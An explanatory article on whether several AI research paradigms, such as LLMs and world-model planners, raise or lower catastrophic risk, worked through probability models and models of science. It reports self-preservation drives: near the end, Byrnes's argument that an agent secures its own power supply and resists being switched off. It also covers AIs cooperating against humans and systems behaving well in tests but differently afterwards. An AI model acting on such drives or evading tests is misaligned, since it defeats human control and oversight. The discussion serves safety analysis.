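# Whether diversity of AI research paradigms increases or decreases catastrophic risk

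## Competing approaches to AI and what is meant by diversity

Researchers have tried several approaches to building artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and one has usually dominated at any given time. The dominant approach today is the large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A smaller, newly funded group pursues other designs, mainly world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. It is an open question whether this split makes a catastrophe more or less likely than a single approach would. Those who favour a mix argue that a hidden flaw in the dominant design would not then affect every system. Sceptics reply that each new kind of system fails in its own ways, which safety researchers must learn from scratch.

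The dominant approach to AI has changed before. In the 1950s researchers programmed computers to follow logical rules, and in the 1980s they built expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge and rules of thumb. In the 2010s they turned to deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns patterns from large amounts of data. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) points out that merit alone does not explain this last change. Many of the ideas behind deep learning were decades old but had lacked suitable hardware until chips designed for video games provided it. Success then drew investment, which paid for more data and computing power, and these led to further success.

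The best-known advocate of a further change is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI Labs. The largest AI companies are investing mainly in LLMs.

### Paradigms, artefacts and techniques

The word "paradigm" has no agreed meaning in AI. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) divides it into artefacts and techniques. An artefact is a conception of what kind of thing an AI system is: an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, a "dialoguer" that holds conversations, or an "estimator" that takes an input and returns a judgement about it, such as a diagnosis. A technique is a method for building one, such as deep learning or reinforcement learning (training by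 reward and penalty). The paper also distinguishes paradigms from trends, which may pass within a few years. A research paradigm, then, is a research community's lasting commitment to a kind of AI system and to the techniques for building it.

Separating artefact from technique is useful because a safety problem may arise for one pairing of the two and hardly at all for another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories. If a classifier sorts loan applications, the artefact is the same whether its builders use a simple decision tree or a deep neural network. With the decision tree, anyone can see why it refused an applicant, for example because their income was below one threshold and their debts were above another. With the neural network, the reason is spread across a very large number of numerical settings, and finding it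 is a research problem.

A change in what researchers build also affects safety. Early work on autonomous vehicles aimed to assist drivers and let vehicles communicate, whereas later projects aim for cars that drive themselves, which raises much broader safety concerns.

### How a large language model works

An LLM is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and other data and then adjust by further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 independent experts contributed, describes the stages. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning an immense body of data from across the internet. In pre-training they feed it to the network. At each point in a text the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. An algorithm compares this forecast with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the network's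 weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, so that the right token becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of

−log p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t),

where x_1 to x_t are the tokens so far, x_{t+1} is the token that follows, and θ stands for the weights. A run of this kind takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The product is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers try to fix this with post-training. They train the model further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning), reward it for outputs that people prefer, and, in mathematics and programming, reward it for correct answers.

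A trained model answers a user's request by computing probabilities for the next token, picking one, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this has brought large gains in mathematics, coding and science. An LLM becomes an agent when developers add software that gives it tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and lets it pursue a goal over many steps.

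### How a world model works

A world model predicts what will happen to an environment, in particular after a given action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, define it by this function and leave the architecture open. Let h_t be the history of observations and actions up to time t. The model compresses the history into an internal state, z_t = e_θ(h_t), and then predicts the next internal state for a candidate action a_t:

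p_θ(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t).

The model may also predict the next observation, a reward and a safety cost. Training typically uses recorded experience, such as a robot's video and the commands the robot received. The model predicts what follows each command, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the prediction and what happened.

A world model can't choose actions by itself, so engineers have to attach it to a planner. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The planner proposes many sequences of movements, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the planner scores each outcome by how close it is to the goal. The arm carries out the start of the best sequence, its camera takes a new picture, and the planning begins again. A system that chooses its actions through this kind of search is called a world-model planner.

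Wang and colleagues describe two further uses of world models. Engineers can train a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, on episodes simulated by the world model, and the policy may then run without the model once deployed. They can also use a world model to test how another system behaves.

World models differ in what they predict. Some generate observations, usually video. Google DeepMind's Genie, for example, produces scenes that respond to a user's actions. Others predict only in an abstract space, and the best known of these is LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). LeCun explains the reasoning behind JEPA in a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). A language model can give every possible next word a probability because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, and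 much of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway.

JEPA therefore discards such detail. An encoder turns the visible part of the input, x, into a representation s_x, and the hidden or future part, y, into s_y. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and s_y. The main difficulty is preventing collapse, in which the encoder gives the same output for every input, making prediction perfect but useless.

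V-JEPA 2, which researchers at Meta and the Montreal institute Mila published in June 2025, extended this kind of training to planning. It first learned from over one million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Fewer than 62 hours of robot video were then enough to turn it into a model conditioned on actions, which robot arms could use to plan without task-specific training. This second step seems essential, as *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites work that attributes JEPA's success in planning to combining action conditioning with prediction in representation space. However, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) cautions that good prediction in that space does not prove that the representation has kept the distinctions a planner needs. *Orca* (2026) lists several successors to JEPA from 2026, including Causal-JEPA,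 which models a scene object by object.

There is some evidence that predicting abstractions rather than pixels affects what a model learns. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared four public video models and found that those trained to predict representations were much more robust to corrupted pixels and more sensitive to the direction of time. The sample is small, and the models come from different teams, so they may differ in more than their training objective.

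A system can generate realistic video without being a world model. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, excludes OpenAI's Sora because its videos are fixed, and a user cannot see what would have happened after a different action. He also notes that researchers still dispute the definition, since some emphasize understanding the world and others emphasize predicting its future.

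### Other approaches, and where the borders blur

Several other approaches have followers:

- reinforcement learning from experience, in which an agent learns mostly by acting and receiving rewards, with little or no human text;
- neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit logic or rules;
- brain-inspired designs, which copy features of nervous systems or of human cognition; and
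- deliberately non-agentic systems, which give estimates or answers but pursue no goals of their own.

Real systems often mix these approaches. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep reinforcement learning with a much older method of searching through possible moves. The line between LLMs and world models is also blurry. LeCun says that an LLM is no longer "pure" if it produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. An LLM agent can use a world model to predict the consequences of a step before taking it, and the world model V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about a video once engineers connect it to a language model.

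Some researchers think LLMs already contain world models, since a network could hardly predict text about physical events so well without some representation of those events. Wang and colleagues accept that a foundation model (a large model with broad training, such as an LLM) may contain a world model, but only if it has a process that predicts the consequences of actions, and that process plays a part in learning, making decisions or assessing them. They would not count a model as having a world model just because it can fluently describe a falling cup.

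The two main rivals, LLMs and V-JEPA 2, are both deep neural networks that learn by prediction from huge quantities of internet data. If a dangerous flaw comes from deep learning itself, switching from one to the other does not avoid it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, up to extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses several possible routes to such harm, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. It also covers fraud with AI-generated content and disruption of labour markets. These harms can be serious and still fall far short of catastrophe, as can a warehouse robot injuring a worker.

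Most recorded AI failures are small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws its evidence about risks that may come with future capabilities from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Inferring the chance of a catastrophe from everyday errors therefore requires an argument that the two have similar causes.

### What "diversity" can mean

People use "diversity" in AI to mean at least three things. Paradigm diversity means that several different research paradigms each receive a real share of effort. Model diversity means that several different models exist, though they may all belong to one paradigm. Developer diversity means that several organisations build AI.

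Diversity of developers is different from diversity of paradigms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve language systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, among its examples of general-purpose AI. Twelve different organisations made them, but all twelve belong to one paradigm. One company can also work on two paradigms, as Meta did when it developed LLMs and V-JEPA at the same time. Separate models may also be more similar than their names suggest, because developers often train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

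Writers often use evidence about one kind of diversity to support a claim about another. If chatbots from rival companies give the same wrong answer, that is evidence about the diversity of models and developers, but only indirect evidence about how a world-model planner would fail. Klinger and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the range of topics in AI papers, then comparing papers with company involvement against the rest. The company papers covered a narrower range, so more companies do not necessarily mean more approaches. However, the study predates ChatGPT, and research topics are narrower categories than paradigms.

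The number of approaches is a poor measure of diversity. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, identifies three properties that are each necessary for diversity but not sufficient. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the elements are spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. Twenty beetle species have plenty of variety but are less diverse than a smaller set of ins, reptile and mammal species. An energy supply that takes 90% from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

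In its simplest form, the measure that Stirling proposes multiplies the shares of each pair of options by the distance between them and adds up the results:

D = Σ_{i<j} d_ij p_i p_j,

where p_i is the share of option i and d_ij the distance between options i and j, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Take three AI approaches that have nothing in common (every distance is 1), with invented shares of 90%, 5% and 5%. D is then 0.0925. Three approaches with equal shares that are only half as different (every distance is 0.5) give about 0.167, so the more even field scores higher although its members resemble one another more.

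Stirling doubts that any single index can weigh the three properties in a way that everyone must accept, and how far apart two approaches are is also a matter of judgement. That judgement is hard to make for AI because, for example, a chatbot and a robot that plans with a world model are very different artefacts but use fairly similar techniques.

Diversity also has drawbacks. Deliberate diversification means backing options that currently look weaker, and Stirling adds that it can sacrifice economies of scale, common standards and accountability. He also observes that advocates of a marginal option like to praise it as diverse, although diversity is a property of a whole system, not of a single option. World models may well deserve support on their own merits, but that would not show that a field that includes them is safer.

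Judging that second claim requires evidence on three questions. The first is whether researchers, companies and regulators put a real share of their effort into examining the dangers of each approach, or focus mainly on the dominant one. The second is whether a second approach could spread powerful systems among more organisations or would leave the same few with both. The third is how likely a catastrophe is when several kinds of system exist side by side, each with its own flaws and perhaps some that they share.

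## Probability models of one approach and of several

Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, considers it lucky that the leading AI laboratories build their systems in much the same way. They all use deep learning, and in particular the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. They train on the same internet text, and they all offer the public a chatbot. Nardo argues that if four laboratories all take the same approach, humanity goes extinct only if that approach is dangerous enough. If they take four different approaches, humanity goes extinct if any of the four is dangerous enough, which is more likely.

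A shared approach also helps safety researchers, who then have only one kind of system to study. Nardo's example is mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what the parts of a neural network compute. The work would be much harder if some laboratories used other network designs, and harder still if some used symbolic AI.

Nardo therefore worried more about Google DeepMind than about OpenAI or Anthropic, despite thinking it was behind them, because its research was less like that of the other laboratories. On this view, secrecy also has a drawback, because it lets the laboratories' research diverge. When Elon Musk hinted that his company xAI would build an AI for science and mathematics, Nardo feared an unfamiliar design with risks of its own, and was relieved when xAI made a chatbot similar to the others.

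Others expect many different AIs to keep one another in check. Suppose an AI running a company lets a factory use up so much oxygen that people suffer. An AI working for a newspaper would have reason to report it, and an AI working for legislators could draft a rule against it. If one AI tried to seize power, most other AIs and nearly all humans would resist because they would have more to lose than to gain. This balance of power requires AIs with different goals, each controlling only a small part of the world and none strong enough to take over alone.

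Critics doubt that the balance would last. AIs with different goals can still gain by trading with each other, and training may reward them for cooperating. Humans have driven many species to extinction without a common plan. Once AIs run most of the media and government, human protests may have little effect.

The idea of mutual checks also supports a mix of paradigms less directly than it may seem. If one copy of an LLM works for a polluter and another for a newspaper, their different instructions may be enough to set them against each other. A second paradigm could add a checker without the first system's hidden flaws. Hubinger, in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, is particularly interested in how similar AIs will be to one another as they become very powerful, and considers how quickly they become so less important than many other variables.

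### Two cases and their arithmetic

Nardo and the believers in mutual checks are considering different kinds of catastrophe. Nardo assumes that one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe whatever the others do, for example by designing and releasing a pathogen that no other AI can contain. This is the any-one-fails case. The believers in mutual checks assume that a sound system can stop a dangerous one, as when several AIs defend a power grid against another that attacks it. Catastrophe then follows only if every system fails, which is the all-must-fail case.

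Suppose that there are four approaches and that each has a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it will cause a catastrophe unless something stops it. These numbers are invented, as are all the other probabilities used below to compare AI approaches. If n approaches are each dangerous with probability q, independently of one another, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − (1 − q)^n in the any-one-fails case, and
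q^n in the all-must-fail case.

If four approaches each have a 10% chance of failing, the risk of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^4 = 34.4% when any one failure causes it, and 0.1^4 = 0.01% when all four must fail. With a single approach, the risk is 10% in both cases. Going from one approach to four therefore more than triples the risk if one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, and divides it by a thousand if one sound system is enough to prevent it.

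Reality may lie between these extremes. Perhaps three sound systems can restrain one dangerous system, but two sound systems cannot restrain two. Catastrophe then requires at least two of the four approaches to be dangerous. The probability of that is 5.2%, about half the risk of a single approach.

Someone who doesn't know which case applies can weigh them. Let w be the probability of the any-one-fails case, and suppose that otherwise every system must fail. The risk with four approaches is then

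w × 34.4% + (1 − w) × 0.01%,

which is more than 10% whenever w is above about 29%. A person who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that one dangerous system is enough should, on these numbers, prefer a single approach. The threshold is well below 50% because four approaches can add 24 percentage points to the risk but can remove at most 10.

With only two approaches, the threshold is exactly 50%. If each has the same chance q of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous plus the chance that both are equals 2q, however strongly their dangers are correlated. A second approach therefore adds as much risk when one dangerous approach is enough to cause a catastrophe as it removes when both must be dangerous. The two-approach result is perhaps the more relevant one, since LLMs and world models are the two main rivals today.

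### Flaws that approaches share

The assumption of independence is hard to defend for real AI systems, since even systems as different as LLMs and V-JEPA 2 both use deep learning. The people who check the systems may also make correlated mistakes. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* warns that this is more likely the more alike safety researchers' intellectual backgrounds are. An error shared by everyone's tests for danger would let several kinds of dangerous system through at once.

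Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because of a single shared flaw. To include it, let c be the probability of a flaw that makes every approach dangerous, and let r be the probability that an approach has a separate flaw of its own. To keep each approach's total danger at q, r must equal (q − c)/(1 − c). The formulas become

1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)^n in the any-one-fails case, and
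c + (1 − c)r^n in the all-must-fail case.

If the shared flaw has a 5% probability, r is about 5.3%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 34.4% to 23.5% if any one failure is enough to cause it, and rises from 0.01% to 5.0% if all the approaches must fail.

| Probability of a shared flaw | Any one of four fails | At least two fail | All four fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.4% | 5.2% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 23.5% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
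| 9% | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The reason is easiest to see with a hundred imaginary worlds, each containing four approaches that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous. On average, 40 of the 400 approaches are dangerous, whether or not the flaws are shared. If every flaw is shared, the 40 are bunched in ten worlds and the other 90 worlds are safe. If the flaws are independent, the 40 are spread over about 34 worlds, most of which contain just one. When one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, bunching is better because the second, third and fourth in a world do no further harm. When sound systems can stop dangerous ones, bunching is bad because the worlds with dangerous systems have no sound ones to stop them.

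A shared flaw matters much more in the all-must-fail case. Even a 1% chance of one raises the all-must-fail risk from 0.01% to 1.0%. Adding approaches can't bring the risk below the probability of the shared flaw, and the second approach provides most of the benefit. With a 5% chance of a shared flaw, two approaches lower the all-must-fail risk from 10% to 5.3%, and four lower it to 5.0%. The third and fourth approaches also raise the any-one-fails risk from 14.7% to 23.5%. If mutual checks are the reason for wanting diversity, these numbers favour having a second approach that is really different over having many.

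The failures of four LLMs from rival companies are not perfectly correlated, because the companies train them separately. A field with one paradigm may therefore already have some of the benefits and dangers of diversity. Researchers can measure how often different models fail together, at least for everyday errors.

### Spreading safety work

Nardo's point about safety researchers may matter as much as the number of approaches. Suppose each approach starts with a 20% chance of being dangerous, each unit of safety work on an approach halves its chance, and the world has four units in total. After u units of work, an approach's risk is 0.2 × (1/2)^u.

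A single approach receives all four units, and its risk falls to 1.25%. If four approaches receive one unit each, each keeps a 10% risk, and the chance that at least one is dangerous is 34.4%. These figures assume that work on one approach does not help the others. If all of it carries over, each approach benefits from four units and has a 1.25% risk, and the chance that at least one is dangerous is 4.9%.

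| Use of four units of safety work | Risk of each approach | Any-one-fails risk |
|---|---|---|
| One approach receives all four | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Four approaches, one unit each, nothing carries over | 10% | 34.4% |
| Four approaches, one unit each, half the value carries over | 3.5% | 13.4% |
| Four approaches, one unit each, everything carries over | 1.25% | 4.9% |

Even if all safety work carries over between approaches, four approaches are almost four times as risky as one when a failure in any of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. If none carries over, matching the 1.25% risk of a single approach would take about six units of safety work on each of the four, or 24 in total instead of four. The extent to which safety work on LLMs would help with world models is therefore one of the most important unknowns.

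In the all-must-fail case, however, spreading the work thinly does little harm. Four independent approaches that each have a 10% risk of failure have a 0.01% chance of all failing, far below the 1.25% risk for a single approach that received all the work. But this advantage would disappear if the chance of a shared flaw that made all four fail were more than 1.25%.

The total amount of safety work may not be fixed, since a new approach can attract researchers and funders who would not have worked on LLMs. If each approach brought four units of its own, the risk that at least one fails would again be 4.9%. The assumption that each unit halves the risk may also overstate the benefit of concentrating work on a single approach, because researchers probably solve the easiest problems first.

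Whether a second approach should exist is a separate question from how to divide safety work once it does. Suppose that companies build all four approaches and safety researchers spend all four units on the most popular one. That approach then has a 1.25% risk of failure, while the other three remain at 20%. If safety work on one approach does not help the others, the risk that at least one fails is 49.4%, compared with 34.4% for an even split. Someone who agrees with Nardo that sameness is lucky therefore has good reason to support research on the safety of world models if world models are coming anyway.

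### Who arrives first, and how long it is alone

Several approaches may also produce a dangerous system sooner. Suppose the time an approach takes to produce a very powerful system follows an exponential distribution with an average of 20 years, so the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year is the same however long researchers have waited. The probability that one approach has not succeeded after t years is e^(−t/20). With four such approaches, independent of each other, the probability that none has succeeded is the fourth power of this, e^(−t/5). The first powerful system then arrives after five years on average instead of 20, which leaves safety researchers a quarter of the time.

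This assumes that each approach advances as fast alongside the others as it would alone. If the four share a fixed budget and progress is proportional to spending, each takes 80 years on average and the first arrives after 20, the same as with a single approach. The actual effect may lie between these two cases, because early spending on a neglected idea often achieves more than the last additions to a large budget. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of spending, for instance, an approach with a quarter of the budget advances at half speed and takes 40 years on average, so the first of the four arrives after ten.

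Mutual checks also depend on timing, because an AI can't restrain another before it exists. In the model with an average of 20 years per approach, the second powerful system arrives about 6.7 years after the first on average, and all four are present only after about 42 years. Until a powerful system of another kind arrives, the danger from the first is 10%, as it would be in a field with one approach. Mutual checks can reduce that danger only if weaker systems can restrain a stronger one, or if the damage takes longer than the gap between the first two arrivals.

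Real arrival times are unlikely to be independent, since faster chips and more data may help all the approaches at once. The first arrival would then usually come later than five years, and the others would follow more closely. Systems from laboratories that share a paradigm may arrive especially close together because the laboratories learn from each other's methods. These systems could then check one another early, but they would also be more likely to have the same flaws.

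### Choosing the safest approach

Now suppose that researchers can reject approaches, which the earlier examples did not allow. They explore all four while the systems are still weak, recognise a safe approach if there is one, and stop the others. Catastrophe then occurs only if all four are dangerous. With independent risks of 10% each, the probability is 0.01%, the same as if the systems could check one another, but only one powerful system ever has to exist. If the researchers can't tell safe approaches from dangerous ones and pick at random, the risk is 10%, the same as if they had explored only one.

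A more realistic test might catch 80% of dangerous approaches and never reject a safe one. If society picks at random among the approaches that pass, the risk is about 2.2%. Much of the reduction in risk comes from the test rather than from diversity. With the same test and only one approach, the risk is 2%, provided that society is willing to do without powerful AI if that approach fails the test. Alternatives help by making this refusal easier. A government that would never give up AI altogether might give up one kind if another were available.

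Stopping the rejected approaches may be the hardest part. If the test is perfect but a ban on dangerous approaches works only half the time, each of the four has a 5% chance of being both dangerous and still in use, and the risk that at least one fails is 18.5%. The ban would have to stop about 74% of dangerous approaches for the four to be as safe as a single approach that nobody would ban. A country or company that has spent years on a rejected design will be reluctant to abandon it, and by then other developers may know how to build it.

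### What models of science add

Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how scientists should divide themselves between rival theories or methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees is more promising, or guess and build models. If every chemist chooses crystallography and only model-building would have worked, the community never finds the structure.

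Let N be the number of chemists, n the number who use crystallography, and p_1 and p_2 the probabilities that crystallography and model-building would succeed with unlimited workers. A further number, k, measures how quickly the methods respond to additional workers. In one version of Kitcher's model, the community's chance of success is

p_1(1 − e^(−kn)) + p_2(1 − e^(−k(N − n))),

and this is greatest when

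n = (kN + ln p_1 − ln p_2)/2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and crystallography and model-building have ultimate chances of success of 60% and 30%. The best division puts about 53 chemists on crystallography and 47 on model-building, which gives the community an 89% chance of success. If everyone uses crystallography, the chance is 60%. An extra chemist adds much less to a crowded method's chance of success than to a neglected one's. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, but he reports that allowing both to succeed leads to similar conclusions.

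Ambition can lead scientists to such a division without a planner. If the chemists compete for a prize, some will switch to model-building because they would share that method's chance of success with fewer rivals. In the example, about a third end up building models, and the community's chance of success is again about 89%. However, if a method achieves little until it has a critical mass of workers, no one gains by switching alone. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A start-up that hires a team to work on world models could have the same effect.

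These results support diversity in the search for a safe design. Kitcher's chemists fail only if every method fails, so the calculation resembles the one for the all-must-fail case. But a divided field is also more likely to find at least one powerful design, and to find it sooner. If that design is dangerous and nobody can stop it, finding it is the event that Nardo fears, even though it would count as a success in Kitcher's model.

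Kitcher also assumes that the chemists will recognise a correct answer when they have one. He makes a similar assumption about rival theories, that a theory is true if it overcomes all its known problems, and calls this very optimistic. The equivalent for AI would be that a system is safe if it passes all its safety tests. Nobody can count on that, particularly if a system behaves well during tests and differently afterwards.

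A community can also give up on a good approach too early. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) simulates scientists who choose between two methods with success rates of 50% and 49.9%. Each scientist starts with random opinions about both. In every round, each makes 1,000 attempts with the method that seems better to them, then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Zollman represents a scientist's opinion of a method as a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates with two parameters, α and β. The expected success rate is α/(α + β), and after s successes in 1,000 attempts the parameters become α + s and β + 1,000 − s.

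Zollman checks after 10,000 rounds whether everyone has settled on the better method. Groups in which everyone sees every result succeed less often than groups arranged in a ring, in which each scientist hears only from two neighbours. When everyone shares everything, a run of unlucky results can make the whole group drop the better method, and then nobody produces the data that could correct the mistake. In a ring, those results spread more slowly, so some scientists keep using the method long enough to show that it works.

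Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach in biopsies from over 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and few took it seriously again until the late 1970s. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who showed that it was right, won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Historians would have to judge how much of the delay was due to Palmer, and *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines the standard account through a digital analysis of the literature.

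If AI researchers behaved in the same way, they might drop a safer design after a few disappointing results and never learn what it could do. However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with groups of 4 to 100 scientists, success rates of up to 70% for the better method and many different amounts of data. It found that limited communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data per round and a small difference between the methods, and that otherwise it slows learning.

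AI has many researchers, and experiments on what a system can do produce a lot of data quickly, so the conditions for the effect seem to be missing in research on capabilities. Evidence about catastrophic dangers is much scarcer, so a premature consensus about them is easier to imagine.

Even in the simulations that favour diversity, it helps only for a while. Zollman finds that scientists who start with very firm opinions also keep neglected methods in use. But if these scientists are also poorly connected, they never agree, and some go on using the worse method. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* finds that many ways of improving group decisions work because the group considers a wider range of solutions for a time and then reaches a consensus. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that whatever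 keeps a community diverse can also stop it from quickly adopting a theory that works.

For AI, this means exploration has to end before the systems become dangerous. A laboratory that persists with a dangerous AI design could harm everyone, whereas a scientist who persists with an inferior method mostly wastes effort. Models of science omit this risk because the inferior methods in them are only less successful.

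### Unequal danger and unequal chances of success

The examples with four approaches at 10% treat every approach as equally dangerous and equally certain to succeed. Neither is likely. Let a_i be the probability that approach i ever produces a very powerful system, and q_i the probability that such a system would be dangerous. If the approaches are independent, the any-one-fails risk is

1 − (1 − a_1q_1)(1 − a_2q_2)…(1 − a_nq_n).

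Suppose the dominant approach has an 80% chance of success, three others have 10% each, and each carries a 10% danger if it succeeds. The dominant approach alone gives a risk of 8%, and adding the others raises this to 10.7%, a much smaller increase than the one from 10% to 34.4%. An approach that will probably fail adds little risk, but for the same reason it is unlikely to provide a check on the dominant approach or an alternative to it.

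Differences in danger matter most when one approach replaces another. Suppose LLMs and world models are both certain to succeed, but LLMs have a 10% chance of being dangerous and world models only 2%. If companies add world models to LLMs, the any-one-fails risk rises from 10% to 11.8%, even though world models are safer. If world models replace LLMs, it falls to 2%. Partial replacement can also reduce the risk. If investment in world models lowered LLMs' chance of success to 80%, and world models had a 50% chance of success, the risk would be 8.9%.

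There might also be only one winner, for example because the first company with a very powerful system attracts all the money and customers. The risk is then the average of the approaches' dangers, weighted by their chances of winning. The number of approaches makes no difference if they are all equally dangerous, and adding a second approach lowers the risk only if it is safer than the first. For example, if LLMs have a 10% chance of being dangerous, world models have a 2% chance, and both are equally likely to win, the risk is 6%. If world models instead have an 18% chance of being dangerous, the risk is 14%.

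## Whether some designs are easier to keep safe than others

In the earlier invented example, the danger is 10% for LLMs and 2% for world models. If one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, adding world models lowers the total risk only if it also reduces the danger from LLMs to below about 8.2%. World models could do this by displacing some LLMs or by helping people control them. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so researchers argue from how each design works. LeCun considers planners built on world models safer than LLMs. Others think LLMs have an advantage because they learn from human writing and reason partly in words. Yoshua Bengio favours systems that answer questions without pursuing any goal.

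### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun set out his design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design has six modules, one of which, the configurator, sets up the others for the task at hand (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*). LeCun shows how the modules work together in his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. A robot might have to carry a cup of hot tea across a room where a child is playing.

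The search works much as it does for the robot arm and the shelf. The perception module estimates the starting state, z_0, from camera images and memory. The actor, the module that chooses actions, proposes movements a_0 to a_{T−1}, and the world model predicts the resulting states, z_1 to z_T. A task objective measures how far the last state is from the goal. LeCun adds guardrail objectives, which assign a penalty to every state along the way. Here the penalty is high if the tea comes close to the child.

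In symbols, the actor looks for the actions that minimise

C(z_T) + G(z_1) + G(z_2) + … + G(z_T), where z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t).

Here f is the world model, C the task objective and G the sum of the guardrail costs. LeCun assumes every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a movement would change the cost. The actor can then improve a plan step by step instead of trying movements at random.

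Longer tasks need several levels of planning. LeCun's example is a journey from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level plans a trip to the airport, which becomes the objective for the level below. That level plans a taxi ride, and a lower one plans the walk down to the street. Guardrails apply at every level.

LeCun calls this safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning an LLM makes harmful outputs less probable, but the model still produces its answer one token at a time, with no step that checks the consequences against a rule. In the objective-driven design, engineers build in guardrails that later learning cannot alter, and every plan must satisfy them before the robot moves. In his 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun similarly argues that an LLM-based agent goes straight from a situation to an action, while the agents that AMI Labs is building predict what an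 action will do and search for one that works.

He also argues that LLMs cannot become reliable without a major redesign. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models often correct their mistakes. If they repaired 99% of them, the 500-token answer would be correct 95% of the time.

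A guardrail in this formula is a cost rather than a barrier, so the search can trade it against other costs. Suppose the short route across the room takes the tea close to the child, at a guardrail cost of 3, while a detour has no guardrail cost but adds 5 to the task cost because the tea arrives cold. The robot takes the short route because its total cost is lower. Engineers can give the guardrail more weight, or they can make it a hard limit that rules out any plan in which the tea comes too close. LeCun does refer to safety constraints in his 2026 lecture. With a hard limit, though, the robot may find no permitted route through a crowded room, and its owner will be tempted to loosen the limit.

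### Errors that a planner's search would find

Engineers also have to turn "do not hurt the child" into a calculation on the robot's internal representation. Measuring the distance between a cup and a child is fairly easy, but determining whether a person has consented to something or whether a business plan is fraudulent is much harder. Engineers would probably have to train a network to do it. LeCun's Harvard lecture lists learning such cost modules as an unsolved problem, along with planning when the world model is inaccurate. If a guardrail is immutable, it can't drift later, but engineers also can't correct any mistakes in it.

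Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, examined the 2022 paper in detail in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He concentrates on LeCun's "intrinsic cost", a fixed module that computes a single number for the agent's discomfort. LeCun suggests that damage or a low battery could raise this number, and that new experiences or joy in nearby humans could lower it. A second module, the critic, learns to estimate how much discomfort a plan will cause later.

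Byrnes argues that several of these drives would work against human control. An agent that treats a low battery as discomfort will favor plans that secure its own power supply if people might refuse to recharge it. Curiosity has a similar effect if people might not give the agent enough novelty. Leaving out these drives would not be enough, because an agent with almost any goal does better if it stays switched on and has more resources, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. An agent designing a better solar cell, for example, will fail if someone turns it off halfway through.

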